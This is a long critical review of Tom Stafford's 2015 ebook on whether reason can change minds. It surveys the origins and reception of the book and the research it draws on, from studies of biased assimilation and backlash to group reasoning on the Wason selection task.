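# Tom Stafford's "For Argument's Sake: Evidence That Reason Can Change Minds"

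## What does the book claim, and how was it received?

*For Argument's Sake: Evidence That Reason Can Change Minds* is a short ebook on the psychology of persuasion by Tom Stafford, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sheffield. He self-published it in July 2015. The book is about rational persuasion, which means changing someone's belief by giving reasons or evidence rather than by relying on liking, status, pressure or habit. Stafford argues that people respond to good reasons more than popular psychology books suggest, and that several well-known experiments on human irrationality support this view when read closely.

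### Origin and contents

Stafford was a lecturer at Sheffield in 2015 and is now Professor of Cognitive Science there, working on learning, decision making, reasoning and bias. General readers knew him as co-author of *Mind Hacks* (2004), a book of home experiments on the mind, and as a writer for the blog of the same name. The blog was active from roughly 2004 to 2020, according to Stafford's *For non-specialist audiences*.

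The book began in January 2014, when Stafford asked readers of the blog Mind Hacks to fund an article through Contributoria, a site where members proposed pieces of journalism and backed one another's proposals. His pitch, *What's the evidence on using rational argument to change people's minds?*, offered 2,000 words on whether it is true that "you can't tell anybody anything". Backers came forward quickly, and a commenter signing as Hugo offered help with the literature. He said that he and Dan Sperber had developed a theory of reasoning which relies on people reacting to good arguments. This was evidently the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, and the finished essay includes the theory.

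Stafford announced the essay in May 2014, in Mind Hacks' *using rational argument to change minds* (2014), and Lifehacker later reprinted it. That October he gave a talk based on it, *The power of reason* (2014), at a Sheffield literary festival. Contributoria did not last long, so the essay had to be published elsewhere. On 1 July 2015 Stafford announced an ebook of nearly 7,000 words. It contains revised and expanded versions of two essays, one from Contributoria and one from The Conversation (a site where academics write for the public), with a new introduction, a guide to further reading and pictures of owls in the style of Goya. The bookseller's listing for Stafford's *For Argument's Sake* gives 7 July 2015 as the publication date and $2.99 as the price. Lists that date the book to 2016 are wrong.

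Stafford did not name the essay from The Conversation in his announcement. It is probably "Anti-vax: wrong but not irrational", from February 2015, because the date fits, the subject is persuasion, and Stafford uses some of the same research about climate sceptics in it. No published table of contents confirms this.

### The view Stafford opposes

Most of Stafford's opponents write popular psychology. In the essay that Lifehacker reprinted, he quotes Dan Ariely's description of people in *Predictably Irrational* as "pawns in a game whose forces we largely fail to comprehend". He also cites Cordelia Fine's *A Mind of Its Own*, with its subtitle about a brain that distorts and deceives, and the journalist David McRaney's *You Are Not So Smart*. The philosopher John Gray goes further, holding that willing decides nothing in nearly all of life and that what people do is the end of a long sequence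 of unconscious responses. Stafford connects these views to a wider effort to explain the mind mechanically and treat humans as one animal among others, which most psychologists accept to some degree. A steady supply of odd findings reinforces this picture, such as the report that people holding a heavy clipboard judge public issues to be more important than people holding a light one do.

McRaney's version dealt most directly with argument. The Marginalian (2014), a literary website, summarised his version a week after Stafford's essay came out. In McRaney's account, when two people argue, the backfire effect (a person believing a claim more strongly after seeing evidence against it) pushes both of them deeper into their original beliefs. Similar pessimism also appeared outside bestsellers. Almost a decade later, the philosopher Dutilh Novaes (2023) wrote that a wealth of evidence seems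 to suggest that arguments are inefficient tools for changing minds, and that disputes often look like games in which people try to score points.

Stafford has a political reason to care whether reason can change minds. Democracy, he writes, assumes that rational persuasion can occur. If he believed the popular books on human irrationality, he would have to choose between his profession as a cognitive scientist and his commitments as a citizen and democrat. He admits that he has this stake in the answer and does not present it as evidence. He also writes in the book that the endorsement of human irrationality is now "at a high-water mark", a phrase readers saved on the book's Goodreads quotes page. The new introduction discusses why psychologists and journalists both enjoy stories about irrationality.

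Stafford looks for evidence of persuasion by argument, which is narrower than persuasion in general. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, McRaney distinguished persuasion from coercion and from anything that takes away the other person's agency. A charming salesman coerces nobody but may still give the customer no reason to buy. Stafford wants to know whether there is hope for people who have good arguments but are neither handsome nor popular. Trust in an expert is a harder case because an expert's word can itself be a reason to believe something, and much of the difficulty with Stafford's thesis comes from this case.

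### The argument

Stafford starts with evidence that seems to count against his view that reason can change minds. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on both sides and, by his account, ended up with more extreme views. He thinks they were behaving sensibly, because they had formed their opinions over years of thought and the experimenters gave them very little evidence. "Who'd want opinions if they were shifted by the slightest counter-argument", he writes. This is a good reply to anyone who treats stubbornness as proof of irrationality, but finding a study weak only justifies keeping an opinion, and the participants would need some further reason to become more extreme.

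A fair test of whether arguments change minds would use strong ones. Stafford claims that strong arguments do persuade if people have the motive and opportunity to think. His evidence for motive is an experiment in which students heard arguments for a new exam that they might have to sit themselves. His evidence for opportunity is an experiment in which people had time to deliberate about a moral argument. Stafford words his conclusion more boldly in the book than in the earlier version, a 2014 essay. In the essay he concludes that strong arguments persuade, while in the book, according to readers who copied out the passage, he writes that "strong arguments alone have power to persuade".

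One commenter on Mind Hacks saw a gap in this in 2014. The students were involved because their own interests were at stake, but people can be just as involved in a question that doesn't affect their interests and offends their moral beliefs. The commenter suspected that such questions are where people start to handle even strong arguments in a biased way. Many political disputes are of this kind, so the objection is relevant to the case Stafford cares about.

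Stafford's strongest evidence comes from problems that have a right answer. Most people fail a certain logic puzzle alone, but most small groups solve it. On mathematical problems, one member who sees the answer is often enough to convince the group, a pattern called "truth wins". Stafford notes that the groups shared a goal and were committed to the task, that their members presumably trusted each other, and that anyone who had the answer could demonstrate it. He also says that for public issues like the death penalty it will never be clear what the right answer is. His best evidence therefore comes from situations very different from the democratic politics that prompted the question. He also reports that people asked to explain how a policy would work became more moderate about it, which is a more modest effect than a group converging on the truth.

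Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (1984), the standard popular work on persuasion, looks like a serious problem for Stafford's case. In *Ideas matter*, a later newsletter essay, Stafford lists its six principles as reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity, which do not include rational argument. He gives three replies in the book. First, much of Cialdini's evidence comes from situations where the persuader already has an argument that is at least halfway rational, so "Rationality is the background against which these irrational factors create variation." Second, the wish to be consistent is something one would hope to find in a reasoning person, even if it sometimes leads people into confusion. Third, a more rational person may over time gain more liking, authority and agreement from others, which would make these cues a rough guide to who is worth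 listening to.

The first reply is by far the best. An experiment that keeps the request the same and varies only whether the persuader has done the listener a favour can measure the effect of the favour, but not how much the reasons behind the request contributed. Cialdini's catalogue therefore cannot show whether reasons matter, which would require varying the arguments. The last reply is speculation, as Stafford signals with a "maybe", and he cites no study showing that rational people are better liked.

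Stafford draws on the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Peter Singer to discuss moral argument. Bloom notes that people have come to reject slavery and accept gay marriage over time, and he credits reasoning with part of the change. Even if moral intuitions are faster than reasoning, reasoning may have helped to form them. Singer explains in *The Expanding Circle* how moral argument can change minds, and Stafford illustrates the explanation with a dispute over food. Saying "I should get more because I'm me" will persuade nobody, but "I should get more because I did more work" might, because it appeals to a rule that others can accept for themselves. The speaker has then endorsed the rule too, so it counts against him if he slacks off tomorrow. People have to look partly beyond their own point of view to argue morally, and the principles they put forward can lead to conclusions they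 did not expect or want.

This is a persuasive account of how moral arguments can bind the people who make them, but it is thin evidence that such arguments caused the great changes in moral opinion. Laws and personal contact changed over the same periods, as new generations replaced old ones, and Stafford does not try to separate the effects. A story that he retells in *Ideas matter*, from a radio series by Jon Ronson, illustrates the problem. In the early 1970s many American evangelicals saw abortion as a Catholic concern. The theologian Francis Schaeffer toured the country with a documentary that included the case against it, and the audiences were lukewarm. Then feminist activists organised protests outside the venues, and evangelicals who hated feminists used their organisations to fill the seats. Stafford draws the lesson that ideas have a life of their own and that accidents steer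 them. But the argument gained its audience because of hostility to feminists, and anyone who looked only at the change in opinion could easily credit the argument alone.

### What Stafford concedes

The essay's conclusion is much more guarded than the book's title suggests. Stafford grants that intuitions, emotions, prejudices and motives influence reasoning. He wishes "good luck" to anyone who hopes to persuade by argument alone, and says they will struggle unless their audience already likes or trusts them, ideally both. He writes that "reason has a quiet power" amid these other forces. He also warns that anyone who argues sincerely is as likely to change their own mind as the other person's.

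Stafford makes a stronger claim when promoting the book in *Books and projects*, where he describes it as showing that "persuasion by reason alone can be a powerful force". The two statements are compatible only if "alone" is read strictly. An experimenter can hold the speaker constant, vary the quality of the argument and find that better arguments persuade people more. That difference is due to the argument alone, but the participants may still have needed some basic trust in the speaker before any argument could persuade them. Stafford's point about Cialdini is that rationality is the background in studies of liking and authority. By the same reasoning, studies of argument may well depend on trust in the background.

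Stafford concedes that people reason badly with those they regard as enemies, and he concludes that mutual respect between opposed groups is "an evidence-based precondition for effective discussion", a phrase that readers saved from the book. When commenters on his announcement debated whether humans are rational or irrational, Stafford rejected the choice. He thought the evidence was more interesting as a guide to how human reason works than as a list of its failures against an impossible standard.

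### The vaccine essay and the problem of trust

If the vaccine essay is the other half of the book, it limits the thesis more sharply than anything in the first half. In *Anti-vax: wrong but not irrational*, on Mind Hacks, Stafford reports his own research on whom the public trusted to inform them about pollution risks. Perceived expertise was a poor predictor of how far people trusted a group, whether government, scientists or journalists. Trust depended critically on whether people thought the group had the public's interests at heart. They trusted friends and family highly, even when they rated their expertise on pollution as poor. The research probably belongs to a project on polluted land, since Stafford also lists a 2007 book chapter, written with three colleagues, on democracy, trust and risk at contaminated sites in the UK.

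Stafford infers from this that people who oppose vaccination doubt the good intentions of scientists, government agencies and journalists, and that "no amount of information from these sources" will convert them. He presents this as an inference from a different subject, and he had no survey of vaccine opponents to support it. He does cite the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who found that many vaccine opponents will give up a mistaken belief about vaccines but become more determined not to vaccinate their children.

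So a sound argument can fail because of who delivers it, before the listener has considered its content. It can also change the listener's belief but leave their decision unchanged, or make it worse. Stafford does not regard the first kind of failure as irrational, hence his title. He thinks it is reasonable for people to discount a source they believe bears them ill will, and that any mistake lies in that belief. This lets him maintain that people are reasonable, but it weakens his case for optimism, because an argument that cannot get through still fails, however reasonable the listener. He advises readers to explain how they think science works and why they trust it, instead of repeating the facts. This is still rational persuasion, now about whom to trust, but he cites no test of the approach.

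Later work made him more hopeful. In *Understanding the reasons for vaccine hesitancy*, a talk that drew on his own studies, Stafford (2026) concluded that attitudes among the vaccine hesitant were mixed and malleable. The finding does not overturn the 2015 claim, because hesitant people are easier to persuade than committed opponents, but it suggests that the claim applies to fewer people than the essay implies.

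### Reception

Few people seem to have read the book. Its Goodreads page shows 20 ratings, averaging 4.00 out of five, and two reviews. No scholarly journal appears to have reviewed it. Stafford was one of four guests on *How to win an argument*, a 19 October 2015 episode of the British Psychological Society's podcast PsychCrunch, and the producers listed the ebook as background reading. Stafford jokes on his website that besides one bestseller he has written "some mediocre selling books", but he doesn't name them. In *Writing*, he presents his newsletter, *Reasonable People*, as a follow-up to the ebook's theme. One of its June 2026 issues is titled "Why we like to believe other people are stupid".

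The book's most prominent reader was McRaney, one of its targets. He hosted Stafford on his podcast, You Are Not So Smart, in May 2022 for the episode *How to create better online environments*, and cited the book that year in *How Minds Change*. In an extract, *Why changing your mind is a feature of evolution, not a bug*, McRaney (2022) writes that Stafford "details dozens of studies" in which groups reach the correct answer where individuals fail.

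This is almost certainly an exaggeration. The book's core essay, as reprinted by Lifehacker, covers two lines of research that fit McRaney's description, one on groups solving the logic puzzle and the other on groups solving mathematical problems. Stafford also discusses deliberative polling, in which people talk an issue over before giving their opinions, but a poll about prisons has no correct answer for a group to find. He expanded the essay for the book, and the reading guide may point to more studies, but a 7,000-word ebook that also covers several other subjects has no room to detail dozens. McRaney also gave Stafford too much credit for the idea. On the podcast Awesome at Your Job, he described "The Truth Wins theory" as a new model that Stafford had put forward, but Stafford had presented it as a finding from other people's work on groups.

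The publicity for *How Minds Change* on McRaney's website credits a committed believer in a 9/11 conspiracy who abandoned the belief, not Stafford, with first changing McRaney's mind about persuasion. The two men also agree only in part. In a summary of the book's main lessons, also titled *How Minds Change*, McRaney tells readers to avoid debate and start by having conversations, because debates have losers and nobody wants to be one.

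## Do experiments show that good arguments change individual minds?

Some of the experiments that Stafford relies on tested whether people can tell a strong argument from a weak one, and others tested whether evidence changes people's beliefs. People who can recognize a strong argument won't necessarily change what they believe or do because of it. Hardly any of the experiments followed people afterwards to see whether they voted or behaved differently, yet the sharpest critics of argument mostly care about politics, where votes and conduct matter most.

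### The death penalty experiment

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students first saw a card giving only the result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of it, judged its quality, explained their judgement in writing and rated their change of view again.

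The students showed clear biased assimilation, judging evidence as stronger when it agreed with what they already believed. When rating how well the researchers had conducted each study, supporters gave 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents rated both negatively, but gave the one that found deterrence a much lower score (−2.1) than the other (−0.3).

Stafford writes that both sides ended up with more extreme views, which psychologists call attitude polarisation. Strictly, both sides *said* that they had. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against. The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment, and their appendix gives the original averages at each stage:

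| Reported change in support for the death penalty | After the result alone | After methods and criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Supporters, study finding none | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Opponents, study finding deterrence | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Opponents, study finding none | −0.9 | −0.8 |

At first both groups reported moving in the direction of the evidence. Once they had read the criticisms, they reported moving towards their own side, whichever study they had just read. This fits the finding in Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and work harder to refute them. With published criticisms, they have some of the refutation already written. The first column needs caution, though, because the two groups did not move in parallel when Guess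 and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online in 2014.

Nearly all the other results did recur. The bias in the ratings was almost as large as in 1979, and the reported polarisation was larger. Guess and Coppock still reject the original conclusion, because people may be poor judges of how their own opinions have changed, and no replication that measured opinions before and after the reading has found polarisation. The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence.

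Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported how their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is uncommon. They noted that some apparent cases are people with no clear opinion forming a moderate one, which differs from a moderate becoming an extremist.

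Stafford's defence of the students was therefore partly unnecessary, because they probably did not become more extreme. Adam Corner's 2012 study of climate scepticism was one of the replications that found no polarisation, but Lifehacker's reprint of the essay cites it only for its evidence of bias. The evidence for that bias is strong, but as Guess and Coppock note, a person can give a study a low rating for quality and still be influenced by it.

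### Backlash and the backfire effect

To test whether evidence pushes people the wrong way, Guess and Coppock defined its effect as Y(pos) − Y(control), where Y(pos) is the attitude a person would express after seeing evidence for a policy and Y(control) is the attitude the same person would express after seeing none. The person has "backlashed" if this number is negative. For evidence against the policy, a positive number would be backlash. Nobody can observe both attitudes in one person, so the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and compared group averages, separately for those who began in favour and those who began opposed. This method can prove that backlash occurs, but not that it never happens in any individual.

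They ran three experiments. The first took place in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, and showed graphs about gun laws and gun deaths to a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Opinions on specific policies hardly changed. On the general question of stricter gun laws, evidence that such laws do not work lowered support among gun-control supporters by seven or eight percentage points. Theories of backlash predict that these people should have increased their support instead. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

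In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two short videos, most of them about raising the minimum wage (the federal minimum was then $7.25). Compared with people who saw one video on each side, those who saw two videos in favour of an increase preferred a higher minimum wage, by about 60 cents among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Two videos against an increase lowered the preferred wage by about 70 cents among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. The 60-cent estimate is the least certain of the four.

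The third experiment returned to the death penalty, with 686 people who read different pairs of studies. Belief that the death penalty deters crime was about one point higher on a seven-point scale among those who read two studies finding deterrence than among those who read two studies finding the opposite, and this difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself differed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. The estimates behind the opponents' figure were not statistically significant. An opponent who thinks execution is wrong whether or not it deters crime has no reason to change position on learning that it does, so people can respond properly to evidence about deterrence without changing their view of the policy.

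Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock conclude that backlash is "the exception, not the rule". The effects were mostly small, and the researchers measured them soon after people saw the material, so the results provide little evidence about how long the effects last.

The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct, has also been hard to reproduce. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010, after correcting false claims in invented news stories about Iraqi weapons and stem cell funding. According to Guess and Coppock's review of the literature, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of the design on a range of issues and found the effect in only one. The review also describes an exception that Stafford had mentioned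 in his vaccine essay, in which people became less willing to vaccinate after a correction, and a second study found the same result. The best remaining evidence for backfire is therefore about people's intentions rather than the beliefs the correction was meant to change.

In slides for a talk, *Reasoning in groups, with human and artificial agents*, Stafford (2026) lists the backfire effect as "rare". He also cites a 2017 study by Aiden Gregg and colleagues, which found that people preferred their own theories, but that this preference was far smaller than their response to evidence. Stafford thinks that experiments on bias mislead because researchers design them to isolate it. The death penalty experiment illustrates his point. Its evenly balanced evidence was ideal for exposing prejudice but could not show how people would respond if the evidence strongly favored one side.

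### Strong and weak arguments for an exam

Stafford's main positive evidence about individuals is an experiment that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1979. They tried to persuade students at the University of Missouri that all students should have to pass an extra comprehensive exam to graduate, an idea the students hated. Half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. Half also believed the change might come to Missouri, while the other half believed it might come to a university about a thousand miles away. In Lifehacker's text, Stafford reports that neither set of arguments moved the students who had nothing at stake. Among those who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments made attitudes less hostile and weak arguments made them more hostile.

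Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor (argument quality) depends on another (personal involvement). It matters to Stafford because the involved students became more discriminating, whereas if they had simply been stubborn, they would have resisted every argument.

A follow-up, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), compared students who had a personal stake in the exam with students who did not. The researchers played recordings of eight arguments to 145 Missouri students, telling some that the exam might arrive the next year and others that it might arrive in ten years. A strong argument might cite rising test scores at universities that had adopted the exam, while a weak one might mention a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The supposed source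 was either a high school class or a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Argument quality made more difference when the exam was close, and the source's expertise made a significant difference only when the exam was ten years away.

Stafford suggested, without offering evidence, that sound reasoning may earn a person authority, and one of the checks in this experiment supports that idea. The researchers asked students to rate how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. Attributing the report to the Princeton professor's commission instead of the high school class raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8. Using strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The students judged expertise partly by the quality of the arguments, so trust in a source and response to argument are harder to separate than Cialdini's list of influences implies.

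Petty and Cacioppo classified an argument as strong if students who considered it in a pretest had mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this brings their central prediction, that strong arguments persuade people who think hard about them, close to being true by definition. If students who thought hard were not persuaded by a "strong" argument, the researchers could conclude that it had not been strong. A conference paper arising from a master's thesis by Van Dijk, *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002), tested the objection by having two judges assess 18 of the exam arguments using standard critical questions. The strong arguments also did better by this measure, so the label reflected more than the students' favourable thoughts. About 3% of the answers counted against the strong arguments,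 compared with 25% for the weak ones.

But the strong arguments had two advantages. They gave better grounds for expecting the exam to have a certain result, and the results they described were more attractive, such as higher starting salaries instead of more parental support. To separate the two, the Dutch researchers wrote new arguments for an oral exam and weakened only the grounds in the weak versions. In one weak version, grades had risen at a university that introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials at the same time. Such flaws made no difference to the attitudes of 60 students at Nijmegen, even among those who might face the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned any of the planted flaws.

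With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on attitudes. The count of thoughts is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the students did not notice the flaws at all. A student who accepts the exam because it will raise graduates' salaries has responded to a reason, which is enough for rational persuasion in Stafford's sense. Such acceptance is weaker evidence that people check whether the reason is true or whether the conclusion follows from it.

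The effect of involvement also depends on why people are involved. People are more easily persuaded by strong arguments when an issue affects their practical interests, but harder to persuade when it touches their values. The second finding supports an objection that a Mind Hacks reader raised in 2014. A doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, reports two experiments in which involvement increased the response to strong arguments only among people who knew little about the topic. Unlike abortion and gun control, the exam was new to most students and touched few of their deeper loyalties.

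In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues published Many Labs 3, which tried to replicate ten psychological findings with students at about twenty sites. One finding came from a later experiment by Cacioppo and Petty, in which argument quality had more effect on people who enjoy thinking than on people who do not. Many Labs 3 did not find this difference, although students did find the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones. Petty and two colleagues then argued that the replication had departed from the original in important ways, and they found the difference when they followed the original more closely. The general preference for better arguments seems better supported than the theory that it is stronger in people who enjoy thinking.

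Many Labs 3 also tested the heavy clipboard effect, one of Stafford's examples of findings that make people look irrational, but did not find it.

### Time to think, and the limits of explanation

Stafford's evidence for opportunity, the other half of his formula, is a 2012 experiment on moral judgement by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene. Participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, together with a strong or a weak argument that they did nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when participants had some time to deliberate before answering. This result counts against the idea that moral judgement is all gut feeling. But it is a single finding about an unusual story in which most people have no practical stake, and it cannot show how far reflection changes settled moral convictions.

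The evidence on explanation is weaker than Stafford believed. People tend to think they understand how something works until they try to explain it, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil at Yale asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as speedometers, helicopters and cylinder locks, and then to write out a full explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices, and fell again after test questions. Stafford counts this as persuasion because people became convinced that they had been wrong. But they discovered the gap in their knowledge through their own reasoning, without anyone arguing with them.

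In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the idea to politics. They asked Americans for their views on policies such as a single-payer health system, then asked half of them to give reasons for their position and the other half to explain how the policy would have its effects. Explaining the policy made people's views more moderate on average, but giving reasons did not.

Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications in 2021. As in the original work, people who tried to explain a policy reported understanding it less well than they had thought, but their political positions became no more moderate. The replications support the book's claim that people adjust their confidence in their understanding, but its claim about political moderation should be dropped.

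### Stein Lubrano's case against argument

The political theorist Sarah Stein Lubrano, author of *Don't Talk About Politics*, takes the opposing view. In The Guardian's *This article won’t change your mind. Here’s why* (2025), she writes that "arguments alone have no meaningful effect on people's beliefs". She thinks that friendships and personal experience change political views instead, partly because people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and so adjust their beliefs to fit their lives. She narrows the claim in *Why Talking Never Changes Someone’s Politics*, where she accepts that people change their minds about scientific issues but holds that new information stops changing their minds once an issue appears political.

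Her most striking example is Donald Trump's criminal conviction in 2024. Before it, 17% of Republican voters thought felons should be able to be president, and directly afterwards 58% did. Many voters evidently changed a general principle so that they could keep supporting their candidate. This is a problem for Stafford, who regards the wish to be consistent as a mark of a reasoning person. That wish does not determine which of two conflicting beliefs a person gives up, and loyalty seems to have decided it here.

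Her evidence for the alternatives is less conclusive. She reports that people are more likely to install a heat pump if their friends do than if someone offers them cash, but this doesn't show how either compares with a good argument. She also credits friendship with gay people for much of the shift in opinion on gay rights. But friends also talk to each other, so this example can't separate the effect of friendship from the effect of argument. Stafford's use of moral progress to show the power of reasoning has the same weakness. Her point that people who live through extreme weather are more likely to believe in climate change fits his view, because the weather gives them evidence.

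The claim that arguments have no meaningful effect on political beliefs is too strong. Guess and Coppock's participants changed their views on the minimum wage after watching videos by strangers, and their beliefs about deterrence after reading short reports. Both issues are political. Stein Lubrano could fairly reply that people answering a paid survey are calmer than people in a family quarrel. The title of a 2025 political science paper, *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, states a conclusion that partly supports her. That conclusion is also consistent with Stafford's concession that people reason badly with those they see as enemies.

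### Debates and votes

Stein Lubrano's best evidence about political conduct is a study of 56 televised election debates. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) compared people's voting intentions before an election with the votes they reported afterwards. The two did not match more often among people interviewed after a debate, as they should have if debates helped voters decide. A debate accounted for at most 3% of the rise in agreement over the last two months of a campaign, and the 2022 version of the paper ruled out an effect larger than half a percentage point. The results were the same whether or not people had watched the debate.

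Le Pennec and Pons's method would have detected an effect even if debates pushed some voters left and others right, so opposite shifts cancelling out can't explain why they found none. An earlier laboratory experiment found large effects on how viewers rated the candidates immediately after a debate in 2004. Le Pennec and Pons measured voting intentions one to three days after debates, and infer that any effect fades quickly.

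But the same study counts against the broader claim that voters ignore what they hear. Its full data cover 62 elections in ten countries, and between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the final two months. As they decided, they changed their beliefs about the candidates and about which issues mattered most. Le Pennec and Pons think that information from the media, activists and other citizens had more effect than the debates, but they did not measure whether that information included good arguments. They also found that voters' policy preferences stayed very stable, which is closer to Stein Lubrano's view than to Stafford's. A voter who learns that a candidate opposes a policy can switch sides without changing their mind about the policy.

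Debates seem to matter more where voters start with less information. Le Pennec and Pons cite experiments with parliamentary candidates in low-income democracies, where debates not on national television had substantial effects on votes. They suggest that the scarcity of political information there may explain the difference. In a rich country with a long campaign, most viewers have heard the candidates' arguments many times before the debate.

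## Why do people reason better in groups?

Small groups solve the logic puzzle behind Stafford's best evidence far more often than individuals do, a contrast that McRaney also featured on You Are Not So Smart. Psychologists usually expect the reverse, because in tasks from brainstorming to tug-of-war, people tend to achieve less together than separately, an effect known as social loafing.

### The Wason selection task

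The psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle in the 1960s. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and in Stafford's version the four cards show E, G, 7 and 6. The task is to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule, so the E and the 7 need turning over. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The G and the 6 can't break the rule, whatever is on their backs, because G isn't a vowel and 6 isn't odd.

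In the essay that Lifehacker reprinted, Stafford reports that over 80% of people choose E and 6 instead. A vowel on the back of the 6 would only be one more example of the rule, even though turning it over feels like a test. People find the puzzle much easier when the rule is familiar. Stafford's example is checking that everyone drinking alcohol is at least 18. It is obvious there that the 16-year-old's drink needs checking and the 32-year-old's does not. So people can look for cases that break a rule, but they often don't when the rule is abstract.

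In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and the rest formed 20 groups of five or six. Half the groups discussed the task straight away, while in the other half each member answered alone first. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. The success rate was 70% for groups that went straight to discussion and 80% for groups whose members had answered alone first.

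A group is more likely than an individual to include someone who sees the answer. If each person has a 10% chance alone, the probability that at least one of five people succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. For a group of six it is 47%. If discussion only spread answers that members already had, fewer than half the groups should have succeeded. The actual rate was higher, which suggests that some groups worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

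However, this calculation depends heavily on the 10% figure. Moshman and Geil's figure for individuals is based on three correct answers out of 32, and Trouche, Sander and Mercier give a usual range of 10% to 20% in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. At 20%, the chance of including a solver is 67% for a group of five and 74% for a group of six, which is almost the rate Moshman and Geil observed. Studies that record every member's answer before the discussion give better evidence that groups discover answers no member already had.

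Conformity probably doesn't explain the groups' success, because most members start with the wrong answer and copying the majority would spread E and 6. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, offer a more serious alternative. They replaced discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which people competed against each other. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group work, and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to sharing information and to feedback about payoffs. People can therefore learn the answer from others without a shared goal, and perhaps without hearing an argument. But a discussion group gets no feedback from payoffs, so its members need another way to tell which answer is right.

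### Truth wins

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis studied how groups settle on answers to mathematical problems. In 1986 they wrote that they expected a group to adopt the correct answer only where a member can demonstrate that it is correct. For that, they said, the group must share a system of logic or mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

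The Wason task meets all these conditions. Someone who understands why the 7 must be turned over can ask what would happen if there were an A on the back, and the others can check for themselves that this would break the rule. They don't have to trust or like the speaker. Nobody can demonstrate an answer about the death penalty this way.

In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether short deductive arguments were valid. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. This is an awkward exception for Stafford, because catching bad arguments is a large part of what he hopes discussion will do.

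### The argumentative theory

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved for producing and judging arguments between people, which could explain the groups' success. Under this argumentative theory of reasoning, people would be expected to be biased when they produce arguments, because someone trying to convince others has little use for reasons against their own view. They can also be lazy, because a listener will object if the first attempt is poor. Listeners need to be stricter to avoid being misled, but they must also accept good arguments to learn anything. A person reasoning alone has the same bias but no one to object, while members of a group criticise one another's arguments.

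In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues compared how people produce arguments with how they judge them. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then to judge arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One of these was actually the participant's own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given shortly before. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they weren't just rejecting anything they thought came from a stranger. The people who noticed the trick may have been those who had thought hardest about their arguments, so leaving them out could exaggerate the effect.

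A published objection to this account of group success is that groups follow confidence rather than good arguments. In 1997, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. In 2013, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that confidence mattered more than correctness during discussion, partly because people who had the right answer but doubted it kept quiet.

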